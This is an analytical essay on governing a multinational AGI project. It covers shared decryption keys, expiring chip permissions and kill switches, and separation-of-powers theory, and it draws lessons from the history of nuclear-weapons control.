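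Fifteen years of root key ceremonies suggest that people from many countries can guard a key together. But the ceremonies are routine, and the officers come to confirm that the staff followed the script, not to decide whether signing is a good idea. The nine founders would have to agree, perhaps within hours, on whether to run a possibly dangerous model, and the ceremonies don't show how a quorum would handle that decision.

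### Six keys out of nine, and 52% of the votes

In Intelsat for AGI, votes depend on investment, while every founder's key counts equally, so the same group of founders could meet the threshold under one rule but not the other. The following calculation is not Forethought's, but it uses only the shares and thresholds in the plan.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, enough to block any decision, but only one of the nine keys. Six keys would be enough to decrypt a model, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders exclude the US. Any of those groups could break the rules and decrypt a model just after the US had voted against releasing it.

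The other founders might want this, because if the US seized its half of the data centres, they could still unlock the model and run it on theirs. The US would probably object to giving its allies a key that works without it. The founders could meet that objection by handing out twelve shares instead of nine, with four for the US and one for each of the others, and requiring nine to decrypt the model. The other eight could not decrypt it without the US, and the US would still need five of them. However, the US could lock its partners out permanently by leaving with its four shares.

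Equal keys also give small states much more weight than they have on the board. If the other eight founders split their combined 15% of the equity according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get a small fraction of 1%. That would be too little for a board seat, which requires more than 1% of the investment, but New Zealand's key would still count as much as America's.

In the main proposal, major decisions also need the consent of six founders, which reinforces the key quorum. The draft treaty omits that condition and doesn't mention keys or kill switches, so it contains none of the technical safeguards against the host.

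Those omissions become serious if companies, which get no votes, invest heavily. If the treaty counted only voting shares, the US would reach two-thirds of the votes once companies held 22% of the equity, nearly all of the 23% on sale. The figure could be lower still, because no country, not even India or China, would receive as much as 1% from the 10% reserved for countries in good standing. If countries without a board seat couldn't vote, the US would reach two-thirds once companies held 12%, about half of what is on sale.

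With two-thirds of the votes, the US could amend the treaty so that its consent alone was enough to decrypt a model. This would not unlock models that the founders had already encrypted, because their threshold keys would still require six shares. But the project could encrypt its next model under the new rule, and the older models would soon lose their value because the field moves quickly.

### After the weights are unlocked

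Once the project decrypts a model in an ordinary data centre, the host can copy it, and nobody can prove afterwards that every copy is gone. A popular model would be exposed this way all day, and a model in training for months. Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible".

One remedy is to send the weights only to chips designed to keep them secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that encrypt a model before sending it, so that only specified other chips can decrypt it. Six founders could then approve a list of chips without giving anyone the weights. Like other trusted hardware, these chips would still be vulnerable to a host with time to attack them on its own soil.

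The founders would therefore want to be able to stop the chips as well. Forethought doesn't say whether one founder could use the kill switches alone or what the switches would do. Cutting the electricity would do little to stop a host that could restore it. Erasing the weights would stop the model unless the host had a copy. Destroying the chips would do the most lasting damage.

Petrie and colleagues describe how a chip could destroy itself when someone tampers with it, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. They would keep this mechanism separate from the rest of the system so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A kill switch that nine governments could use from abroad would have to work remotely, and a hacker who gained access to it could wreck the whole project.

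A remote switch also needs a working connection. If the US were about to seize the data centres, it would presumably cut the cables first, and the other founders' commands would never arrive. The solution is to make the chips stop unless the founders keep sending them a signal to continue.

### Permission that runs out

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a simple version of this in *d/acc* (2025). Every industrial-scale AI machine would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. Buterin would do this only if making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes proved too weak.

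The same signatures would work on every machine, so the three bodies couldn't stop one machine without stopping them all. Buterin likes this because a shutdown that depended on the law would probably exempt armed forces. Shared signatures would also prevent the three bodies from singling out a country they disliked. He would leave consumer hardware out, and he thinks the nuisance of going online every week would create pressure to keep it out.

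A switch that stops every data centre at once suits a worldwide pause much better than it suits a response to a seizure by one member. To stop American data centres, the other founders would have to stop their own too, cutting off every hospital and company that relied on them. The US might doubt that they would do it. Signatures that worked for one site at a time would make the threat more credible, but the founders could also use them to bully each other.

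Buterin concedes that the scheme has holes and would only be a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

The more ambitious design from Petrie and colleagues, which a British government research agency commissioned, would allow finer control. It seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the hardware erases its secrets. The processor can also enforce rules, such as a limit on the computing power used for one model. It could require several states' approval for a large training run while still letting a hospital query a model on the same chips.

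To keep the chips up to date, the processor could require an update at regular intervals, for example every three months, and block the chip if none arrived. The authority could also issue licences that expire. When an update or licence ran out, the chip could fall back on a simple set of restrictive rules, such as permission to run only in small clusters, instead of shutting down completely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the same study, also treats this fallback as a bill of rights.

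A host that seized the project just after a renewal would have nearly a week before its permission expired under Buterin's scheme, but nearly three months with quarterly renewals. Three months might be enough for the US to rebuild a missing part of a split model. The interval in the Petrie design is adjustable, but shortening it would probably take an update, which the host could put off installing until its current permission expired. So the founders would have to choose a short interval from the start.

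A permission with an expiry date also depends on a clock that the host cannot turn back. A licence could instead cover a set amount of computation, with each chip counting its own operations and stopping when it has used up its allowance. Such a licence could arrive on a memory stick, without an internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends offline licensing of this general kind as a nearer-term measure. It also recommends "fixed sets", which typically let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips.

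That paper described the guarantee processors as still conceptual in 2025. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but thought very strong physical security could take several years to achieve. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras, with a modified network card to enforce the rules. They would also need occasional physical inspections. A host could expel the inspectors, but the other founders would know something was wrong and could refuse the next renewal.

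### Six to start, one to stop

When chips need repeated permission to keep running, the number of founders who must agree to renew it determines how many can stop the chips. If renewal takes six of nine founders, any four can stop the chips by doing nothing, and if it takes all nine, any one can. A separate kill switch lets the founders choose the two numbers independently.

| Arrangement | Needed to start or continue | Enough to stop | Delay before it stops |
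|---|---|---|---|
| Internet root key, from IANA | Three of seven officers at a site | Five of the seven, unless the operator overrides them | Until the prepared signatures run out, usually about three months |
| Decryption key, from Forethought | Six of nine founders | Four, before decryption | Cannot stop a copy that someone has already decrypted |
| Kill switches, from Forethought | Not applicable | Unspecified, perhaps any one founder | None, if the signal arrives |
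| Weekly signatures, from *d/acc* | All three bodies | Any one body | Up to a week |
| Guarantee processors with a six-of-nine rule, adapted from Petrie and colleagues | Six of nine founders | Any four | Up to three months, at the example interval |

There is a good case for making it easier to stop a model than to start one. Stopping a safe model by mistake loses the project some time, but if the founders start a dangerous one by mistake, they may not be able to undo the damage. A single veto also protects the project when most of its members are wrong or are under the same influence.

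This argument depends on the project's monopoly. If a rival outside the project were a few weeks behind, a mistaken stop could give it the lead, and that might be just as hard to undo. Letting any one founder veto the project also gives each of them bargaining power. South Korea could threaten to halt the project until it got a better share of the profits. A foreign power that wanted to delay the project would need to corrupt or hack only one of nine governments.

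The founders could reduce these problems by requiring more of them to agree to longer stops. One founder might be able to halt training for three days, and two for a month, while four could stop it indefinitely by refusing to renew. A limit on how often a founder could act alone would prevent it from imposing one three-day stop after another. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for an American project also makes short stops easier than long ones. Destroying the chips should take at least as many founders as starting them, because destruction can't be reversed.

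The graded approach is weak against a seizure, because the host would ignore the rules about who may stop what. The three-day stop would work only if the hardware enforced it, and the host would spend those three days attacking the hardware. In the same three days, the other founders would have to find the fourth government needed to refuse the next renewal. They would be wise to agree beforehand that expelling inspectors or cutting the cables is a reason to refuse.

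Stopping the project's own chips would also do little good if the host could copy the weights to its private companies' data centres, so the system would have to include those too. Petrie and colleagues expect that an international body would need to monitor all the relevant chip factories and register every powerful AI chip. A safeguard meant to restrain one project would then extend to every large data centre in the world.

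### Who may change the rules in the chip?

The rules in a guarantee processor could come from the chip's owner, a single government or a quorum of states. Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes to an international set of rules should require signatures from key states or from a large majority of all participants. This would make it hard for any powerful state to abandon the agreement alone, and would give smaller states more reason to trust it.

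They also recognise that whoever sets the rules can, with very little effort, exert great power over how people use the chips. One advantage they claim is that states could deal with new problems without negotiating a new treaty each time, but this is also the main drawback for anyone worried about the authority growing. Parliaments usually have to ratify a treaty, and the public can argue about it. A quorum of officials, however, could halve the permitted size of a training run by sending out an update, which would take effect on every chip within three months.

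Ideally, the chips would reject certain updates no matter who signed them. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely not feasible, at least at first. Someone would have to define a "backdoor" or a "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one, and then write a bottom layer of software that nobody could correct. They add that those who set the rules might not choose to restrict themselves.

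Without such a limit, a quorum can also change who must sign future updates. Six founders could approve an update that let five of them, or the US alone, sign the next one. They might have a good reason, such as a cyberattack that had disabled four governments' keys. Once the chips had installed the update, the six could reverse it only if whoever now had the power to sign agreed.

Requiring different quorums for different changes would help. Six founders might be enough to renew the existing rules, while all nine would have to agree to change the list of signatories. Part of this could work with today's methods, because a chip can require nine signatures for any update but accept six for a licence that only extends its permission. However, a single founder could then block an urgent security fix.

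Petrie and colleagues also offer a gentler option that doesn't need a central rule-maker. In a "binding commitment", owners place their own chips under a rule that they cannot remove for a fixed period, and others can check that the commitment is real. The US could bind its half of the project's chips for a year to run only models that six founders had approved. If it promised to renew each commitment three months early, a failure to renew would give the others three months' warning.

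Neither approach can permanently stop a determined chipmaking state from breaking away, because the state can start producing chips without the extra hardware. Petrie and colleagues argue that an agreement could still last if a state that broke away had at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and states regarded winning as at most about 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance of power.

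In a simplified calculation that counts both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe as zero, breaking away is only slightly better than staying. With a 75% chance of winning, it is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for staying. With a 90% chance, it is worth about 1.2. A host with half the project's chips and the world's largest AI companies might well think its chance was that high, especially if an intelligence explosion had begun. The other founders would have to keep that chance down by ensuring that the host's chips stopped working soon after it broke away.

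## Does separating powers stop an institution from expanding?

Shared keys and expiring permissions might restrain a host that breaks the rules. They do little to prevent mission creep, the growth of an institution's powers beyond its original purpose, because the states that hold the keys also vote for each new power. The usual remedy is functional separation, which gives development, deployment and enforcement to different bodies, though the question of whether such separations last long predates AI.

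### Madison's two conditions

James Madison agreed with the French philosopher Montesquieu that the same people should not make the laws, carry them out and judge cases under them. But he doubted that writing this rule down would make it last. In *The Federalist 48*, one of many newspaper essays he wrote in 1788 to defend the proposed American constitution, he called written limits "parchment barriers" and described two states whose legislatures had ignored them.

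Virginia's constitution separated legislative, executive and judicial powers on paper, but the legislature controlled the pay of the governor and the judges and decided whether some of them kept their jobs. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, complained that the legislature had decided many cases that belonged in court and was getting into the habit of directing the executive.

Pennsylvania had a council of censors to check whether each branch had stayed within its powers. In 1783 and 1784 the council found that the legislature had repeatedly violated the constitution. It had passed laws without first printing them for the public, infringed the right to trial by jury and altered judges' salaries. In *The Federalist 50*, included in Madison, Jay and Hamilton's *Selections from the Federalist*, Madison noted that some of the council's leading members had held office during the years under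 review, and he saw no sign that its findings changed what the legislature did.

Madison's answer in *The Federalist 51* was to give the officials in each branch both the means and the personal motives to resist the others. Each branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the others' officials and setting their pay. But the branches should not be completely separate, because each needs some power over the others' work, such as a veto. Madison also accepted that the branches would never be equally strong, so he wanted to divide the legislature, which he took to be the strongest, and strengthen the weakest.

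The strongest body in an AI authority would be the one that builds the models. It would spend most of the money, employ most of the experts and be the first to know what a new model could do. By Madison's reasoning, the authority should have at least two laboratories. Its inspectors should have a budget that the treaty fixes years in advance, the power to halt a training run, and no need to rely on the laboratories for their next job. Without these protections, Madison would expect the laboratory to make the real decisions, even if a deployment board continued to meet.

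Few of the designs pass this test. The auditors who might complement MAGIC have no stated powers, and in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" one board controls both release and enforcement. Hastings-Woodhouse's American project comes closest, because its developers need an expert board's approval to proceed, but everyone in it works for the same government.

Madison also relied on two things that an AI authority might lack. He considered dependence on the people the main control on government and other safeguards secondary, but no public would elect the heads of an AI project. He also thought a large republic safer than a small one, because having more competing interests makes a majority less likely to unite against everyone else. The founders in MacAskill's plan are the United States and eight friendly countries, which would probably agree on many things the rest of the world would resent.

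### Why the bodies have to agree

Two centuries later, economists turned parts of this argument into mathematics. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, considered officials who can divert public money to themselves and voters whose main weapon is to throw them out of office. The logic is roughly as follows:

1. With one official, the voters can't prevent all theft, because the official could grab everything and accept losing the job. They have to tolerate enough theft to make keeping the job more attractive than the grab.
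2. With two officials who can each draw on the treasury alone, each gets only part of the rewards of office and so has less to lose. But either could still grab most of the money. The voters may have to tolerate more theft in total than before.
3. If one official sets the size of the budget, the other decides how to spend it and both must agree, the first gains nothing from a larger budget and has no reason to approve one.

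*Separation of powers and accountability*, a 1997 working paper by Persson, Roland and Tabellini, calls the worse outcome in the second step a "common pool" problem. It resembles overfishing, in which each boat takes too much because the others will take whatever it leaves.

The parts of an AI authority would draw on a common pool, the member states' tolerance for its demands. If the laboratory can demand more chips and the inspectorate can demand more access to data centres, each without the other's consent, the authority might expand faster than an undivided one. It would be safer for one body to decide how much computing power the project gets and another to decide how to use it. In MacAskill's plan, the same board would make both decisions.

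Requiring agreement also filters out bad proposals. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, describes a calculation by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz that applies well to proposals for new powers. Suppose each of two bodies accepts 10% of bad proposals and rejects 10% of good ones. If both have to accept a proposal, 1% of the bad ones and 81% of the good ones get through. If either body's approval is enough, 19% of the bad ones and 99% of the good ones get through. Requiring both approvals is better when bad proposals are common or very harmful, and they would be very harmful if a new power were hard to take back. These figures assume that the two bodies make their mistakes independently, which they wouldn't if they relied on the same advisers.

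However, separating powers can make a president easier to bribe, according to a model in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013). In the model, the president sets taxes and the legislature decides the spending. Since the president can no longer profit from the budget, a rich lobby can buy lower taxes with a small bribe. Poor voters may then prefer a president without checks, who is too expensive to bribe. This could help explain why voters in several Latin American countries have willingly removed checks on their presidents. Requiring more bodies to agree can raise the price again, because the lobby has to bribe all of them.

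A deployment board could also be vulnerable to bribery. Its members might be modestly paid officials with no stake in the project, deciding whether a company may sell a product worth billions. Giving them a share of the profits would make them harder to bribe but also more eager to approve the product.

### What a second inspector saves

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied bribery from the inspectors' side. Their *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (1999) argues that dividing supervision among several regulators protects against capture, in which a regulated firm wins over its regulator. Laffont's 2000 paper gives a simpler model, in which a monopoly hides its low costs and regulators look for proof. The same formulas can describe a developer that hides a breach of safety rules. The amounts in the following example are invented.

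Suppose the developer would pay up to $100 million to keep the breach quiet, and two independent tests each have a 50% chance of revealing it. To prevent bribery, the authority rewards inspectors for reporting evidence, and the reward must at least match the bribe. An inspector who runs both tests could demand $100 million to stay silent, so the authority has to pay that much whenever either test reveals the breach.

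An inspector gains less by staying silent when two inspectors run one test each. An inspector who finds the breach doesn't know whether the other has found it too. Half the time the other inspector has found it and will report it, in which case the developer has no reason to pay for the first one's silence. A bribe is therefore worth only $50 million to the inspector on average, and the authority can match that by paying $50 million for each report.

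| What the tests reveal | Chance | One inspector runs both | Two inspectors, one test each | Two inspectors who coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reveal the breach | 25% | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Only the first does | 25% | $100m | $50m | $100m |
| Only the second does | 25% | $100m | $50m | $100m |
| Neither does | 25% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Average cost of preventing bribery | | $75m | $50m | $75m |

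The second inspector cuts the cost by a third. The saving disappears if the two share their findings before deciding whether to report, because they can then sell their silence together. A flat reward also fails if each inspector expects the other to be corrupt, since silence is then worth the full $100 million. Laffont's solution is to pay the whole $100 million to an inspector who reports what the other didn't, and nothing when both report. This costs the same on average.

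The size of the saving depends on how much the inspectors' work overlaps. If their tests always gave the same result, neither could take a bribe to hide a breach while the other was honest, because the other would report it. The authority would then have to pay practically nothing to keep them honest. But identical tests would reveal only half of all breaches, while independent tests would reveal three-quarters. An AI authority would want some tests of each kind, which is an argument against giving every inspectorate exclusive territory.

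Laffont also warns against having supervisors supervise each other, because they can easily trade favours. This is a problem for Madison's approach. If the inspectorate reviews the laboratory's safety and the laboratory reviews the inspectorate's competence, they may exchange favourable reports. Having the inspectors answer to somebody other than the laboratory avoids this but gives the laboratory no protection from bad inspectors.

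Laffont found that separation would often be more valuable in developing countries, because corruption is easier there, but also harder to implement for the same reason. International politics has a similar problem, since courts and police are weaker there than in most countries. He also found that a majority that owns shares in the regulated firm has less interest in separating the regulators than one that doesn't. So the members with the most equity in an AI project would probably be the least eager to divide its inspectorate, and in MacAskill's plan they would also have the most votes.

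### One party, or one state, behind every body

Madison expected officials to defend the powers of their own branch. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that American officials are more loyal to their party than to their branch. When different parties control Congress and the presidency, the branches restrain each other. When one party controls both, the check largely disappears, although the constitution hasn't changed.

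The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) gives the example of members of Congress who object to a president's overreach only when the other party is in power. They are protecting their party, whereas Madison would have expected them to protect Congress whichever party was in power. He had seen similar partisanship in Pennsylvania, where the council of censors split into two fixed parties that opposed each other even on unrelated questions.

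In an international authority, a dominant state could take the place of the party. Suppose the nine founding members set up separate boards for development, deployment and enforcement, with votes on all three weighted by investment. The United States would have a majority of votes on each board, and its three delegations would take instructions from the same president. On any question decided by a simple majority, three boards would provide no more protection than one.

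Giving each board a different electorate would help. Investors could control development, each member could have one vote on deployment, and states without large AI industries could appoint the inspectors. A state that wanted to control all three boards would then have to win over three different groups. The United States might refuse to join on those terms, since it would be paying for about half the project.

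Even if rival states controlled different boards, they might not defend those boards' powers. The legal scholar Gregory Elinson argues that Congress has not consistently defended its own powers, even when the president's opponents had a majority there. He examined the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump and major attempts to reform immigration, healthcare and social security, and concluded that disagreements within parties matter more than the usual theories allow. By analogy, a Japanese-led inspectorate might give up some of its rights in exchange for American help with defence. Disagreement within the United States among Congress, the courts, the armed forces and the AI companies might restrain the project more than a foreign chairman could.

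### Many agencies, or one that keeps growing?

Madison was designing a single government, but David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist, wanted many separate international agencies. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), he proposed that states set up one for each practical task, with whatever members and powers that task required. He thought railways needed organising by continent, for example, and aviation needed a worldwide body. Many people who wanted a lasting peace during the Second World War hoped instead for some kind of world government, to which states would transfer at least some of their political powers (Rosenboim 2013). Mitrany thought separate agencies could meet the world's most urgent needs without a political authority above them all.

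An AI regime along these lines would have no central authority that needed limiting. The countries that make chips and lithography machines could run an agency to track chips. A larger group of countries could run one to test models, and a third agency could hold the keys to the model weights. No single majority of countries would control all three. Each agency would probably stay close to its task, because its members joined for that task and its staff know little about anything else.

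Some agencies, such as the International Telecommunication Union (founded in 1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874), still do recognisably the same kind of work as when they began. But neither ever had much that a government would want to seize. AI also fits Mitrany's scheme less well than railways do. A railway authority can't use its trains to run a postal inspectorate or an army, but an agency with a general-purpose AI could do other agencies' jobs, perhaps better than they could.

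Mitrany thought that each task states handed over would take a slice of their sovereignty with it, and that enough slices would eventually move the real seat of authority. He welcomed this. For anyone afraid of an AI authority, his scheme would prevent a single body from holding all the power, but it wouldn't keep that power with the states.

The political scientist Ernst Haas expected separate powers to merge. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries had founded in 1951 to put those two industries under common management. He argued that integrating one important sector creates pressure to integrate others, a process he called spillover. For instance, coal and steel policy can't work well if governments keep separate policies on the transport that carries them.

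Niemann and Schmitter (2009) note that scholars have used "spillover" for different processes, which has caused some confusion. It can mean that one task is technically hard to do without controlling a related one, that businesses, unions and parties start asking the central body to do more, or that the body's own officials look for new work. Functional separation would help most against ambitious officials, because none of them would run the whole system. It would do little about the technical pressure to expand, since the tasks would still depend on one another.

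The pressure to expand could be strong in AI, because inspectors can hardly enforce a limit on training runs without knowing where the chips are and what each large cluster is doing. A treaty that began with only that limit might grow, through a series of reasonable steps, into something like MIRI's draft agreement, which also restricts research.

European history partly supports Haas. In 1957 the six countries created two further communities, one for atomic energy and one for a common market, each with its own executive. Ten years later they merged the three executives, which had separate functions, into a single Commission because they found that more convenient. When the coal and steel treaty expired in 2002, the European Community took over the remaining work.

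But the growth was not automatic. France's parliament rejected a plan for a European army in 1954, and Charles de Gaulle halted much of the Community's business in 1965 by withdrawing his ministers. By the 1970s Haas himself considered his theory outdated. Rosamond defends him in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* against the charge that he relied too heavily on spillover, and reads the theory as more flexible than its critics allow. Europe's members pooled trade rules, farming and eventually money, but kept their own armies. An AI authority might likewise acquire new inspection powers more easily than weapons, although a sufficiently capable AI system might already be a weapon.

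### What the law allows an organisation to assume

An international organisation can gain powers without anyone amending its treaty. In September 1948 Jewish militants in Jerusalem murdered Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted to know whether it could claim compensation from the government responsible. Its Charter didn't mention such claims, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the UN could make one. The Court held that the UN must have powers not stated in its treaty if they are "essential to the performance of its duties." Lawyers call these implied powers. Judge Green Hackworth dissented in part, arguing that an implied power must be necessary for exercising a stated one. His test would leave much less room for growth, because a treaty usually describes duties and purposes more broadly than powers.

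The Court went further in 1962. The General Assembly had set up a peacekeeping force in the Middle East in 1956, after British and French vetoes blocked the Security Council. The Soviet Union refused to pay for that force or for the UN's peacekeeping operation in the Congo, and France refused to pay for the Congo operation. The Assembly asked the Court whether members had to share these costs. By nine votes to five, the Court concluded that they were expenses of the UN. When the UN acts in a way that is appropriate for one of its stated purposes, the Court presumes that it has not exceeded its powers.

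The Court also said that if an action is within the organisation's functions but the wrong organ takes it, the mistake is an internal irregularity, and the organisation may still have to pay for it. This would be a serious weakness for an AI authority. If training models was one of the authority's functions and the enforcement body started training its own, the breach wouldn't necessarily invalidate the resulting contracts, and other governments and suppliers could still hold the authority to them.

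In 1993 the World Health Organization asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons in war would break international law. Three years later the Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. It explained that international organisations, unlike states, do not have general powers. They have only the powers their members give them for particular purposes, a rule the Court called the principle of speciality. The Court said the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons whether or not their use was legal, but that questions about force and disarmament belonged to other parts of the UN system. On the same day it answered a similar question from the General Assembly.

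The two lines of reasoning are compatible, since the WHO also has implied powers, but only ones that serve health. Separate organisations with separate treaties therefore have better legal protection against each other than separate boards inside one organisation, because each has its own narrow purpose. That protection depends on how the purpose is worded. A mandate "to verify that no member trains a model above the agreed limit" could imply a right to inspect data centres, while a mandate "to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity" could imply almost any power.

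This protection is limited because the Court's advisory opinions don't bind anyone, and only the UN's main organs and bodies that the General Assembly has authorised can ask for them. An AI project outside the UN could not request one itself. A treaty could set up its own court, but such courts don't always favour narrow powers. The Coal and Steel Community's court accepted a version of implied powers in 1956, four years after it started work.

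### Five ways to undo a division

The members can vote to merge the bodies. The proposed safeguard is a very high threshold for amendments, such as the consent of all nine founders, with chips that reject a new list of signatories unless all nine have signed it. Germany's constitution goes further and forbids any amendment that would abolish certain basic principles, including the separation of powers. If enough states want to, they can get around such a clause by abandoning the treaty and signing another. A high threshold helps against a slim majority or a single powerful member, but not when the same accident has just frightened all nine governments. It also doesn't stop a body from expanding by interpreting its existing powers broadly.

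The same state or group of states can also control several bodies. Different voting rules and different appointing states make this less likely, but influence doesn't always depend on votes. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have separate boards, but the United States is the largest shareholder in both, and for decades an informal understanding has ensured that an American leads the Bank and a European leads the Fund. An AI treaty could not prevent a similar understanding, but a rule that no country's nationals may lead two of the bodies would at least make it more visible.

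A host government can seize the site. Agreements with host countries usually make an international organisation's premises legally inviolable, but a determined host can ignore them. Chip permissions that expire give the other members stronger protection, though the host can stockpile permissions before a seizure and attack the hardware afterwards. Physical custody can also shift without a political crisis to whoever is prepared to use the technology, as it did when the American military gradually took over atomic weapons from a civilian commission.

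Whoever lacks one part of a system can rebuild it. The host of a split model could retrain the missing layers, so the proposed defence is to make them expensive to replace and to stop the host's chips in the meantime. An institution can also rebuild a missing body. A laboratory that dislikes the official inspectors might set up its own testing department, publish its results first and persuade governments that the official inspection is a waste of time. The treaty could require the official inspectors' signature before any release, but that signature would soon become a formality if nobody took the inspectors' work seriously.

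The last danger is that every other body depends on the developer for expertise. The deployment board, the inspectors and the states holding the keys all need to know what a model can do, and the people who trained it know most. Madison's remedy of independent pay and appointments doesn't solve this, because an independent inspector may still not understand the model. The proposed safeguards are to give these bodies their own technical staff, direct access to the model and tests that the developer hasn't seen, such as those Hassabis wants his standards body to write. These safeguards require experts whom the laboratories haven't already hired at much higher salaries, and enough computing power for serious experiments. An inspectorate with both would be much closer to being able to build a frontier model itself. It could save on staff by using AI systems for much of the testing, but the most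 capable ones would come from the laboratory it was inspecting.

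## What happened when control of nuclear technology was divided?

Governments have tried several of these divisions with atomic bombs and nuclear reactors. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority with plants in many countries. The same year it put its own bombs in the custody of a civilian commission, although the armed forces would drop them. It later shared the keys to sixty missiles with Britain, and in 1974 it broke up the commission, which was both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. These four cases are a small sample, and all involve the United States. The international plan never took effect, but the other three arrangements had to work under pressures that no AI design has yet faced.

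### Plants in many countries, under one owner

In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world might control atomic energy. Its five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, did most of the work. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), rejected the obvious solution, a treaty banning atomic weapons and a team of inspectors to enforce it. They thought inspection could not provide adequate security while nations ran their own plants. A country that enriched uranium for power stations would be doing much of the work needed for a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess its intentions.

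*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed giving all dangerous work to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would control uranium and thorium mining, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations could do other research and run safe power reactors under its licence. Inspectors would not need to judge anyone's motives, because a national plant for making bomb material would break the rules whatever its purpose.

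But every plant stands on some country's territory. The nine founders of MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would have the same problem with data centres. The consultants proposed a strategic balance, in which the authority's charter would settle where its plants and stockpiles went, so that if one state seized those on its soil, others would still have plants and material on theirs. If five powers each hosted a fifth of the capacity, a state that seized its share would make enemies of the other four, which together would have four times as much.

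The United States had the most to lose from the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which envisaged that no nation would own atomic weapons, bomb material or the plants to make it once the plan was in full operation. The Americans would also have to share their knowledge, and the consultants admitted that any of it could help a rival build a bomb sooner, so they wanted the handover to happen in stages over several years.

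Two parts of the plan raise concerns about mission creep. First, the authority would keep re-examining the line between dangerous and safe work, so it would have a say in how far its own monopoly extended, much as MAGIC would with its compute threshold. Second, the line was less firm than it looked. It depended partly on denaturing, which means adding something to bomb material that makes it hard to use in a weapon. According to the Department of State's press notice on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the Manhattan Project, called its leading scientists together less than two weeks after the report's publication to review how much safety denaturing gave. They concluded that it would not be enough by itself.

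### Baruch's penalties and Gromyko's objections

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but added swift and certain punishment for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or obstructing its work. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Acheson thought this would wreck any chance of Soviet agreement and achieve nothing. He had a point, since punishing a great power would mean war whether or not it had a veto. The consultants had at least tried, through their strategic balance, to make seizure unattractive without a war.

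Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy the existing ones, all of which were American. He rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which takes the Soviet side, stresses that the authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States clearly held the majority.

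Gromyko set out his objections more fully in the Security Council in March 1947. According to a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he argued that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs. He opposed letting the authority interfere in a state's economic life, and he insisted that only the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, could punish violations.

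These objections were convenient for a government that was secretly building a bomb and did not want inspectors to find it, but they were also accurate. An authority that controlled uranium and licensed reactors could have limited the electricity supply of a country it disliked without breaking any of its own rules. China could raise much the same objection to a project that decided who may train large AI models and gave the United States 52% of the votes.

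In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. That February, Gromyko told the UN Security Council (1947) that the commission had clarified each state's views but had reached no agreement. The commission gave up in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The negotiations failed because the Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviet government wanted the bombs gone first. As a result, nobody found out whether a strategic balance would have deterred a seizure.

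### Eleven civilians and five hundred servicemen

In July 1945, three days before the first atomic test, an army general took over the plutonium from the Los Alamos scientists by signing a receipt for it. Congress reversed that transfer a year later with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made a commission of five civilians responsible for developing and making atomic weapons and for holding them until the president ordered their release. The armed forces would plan how to use the weapons and would drop them in a war.

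Supporters of the Act thought that an elected president should control nuclear weapons through civilians, and that scientists would work more willingly for civilians. The commission had legal custody of the weapons for about twenty years, but actual custody for much less time. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), traces the decline of that custody order by order.

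Military officers began asking for the bombs almost immediately. They argued that they needed instant access in an emergency, and that nobody could rely on a weapon without practice in handling, assembling and repairing it. They also wanted a single chain of command, because if two authorities shared one function, each might assume the other was handling something essential. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain and that scientists who inspected them regularly would find ways to improve them.

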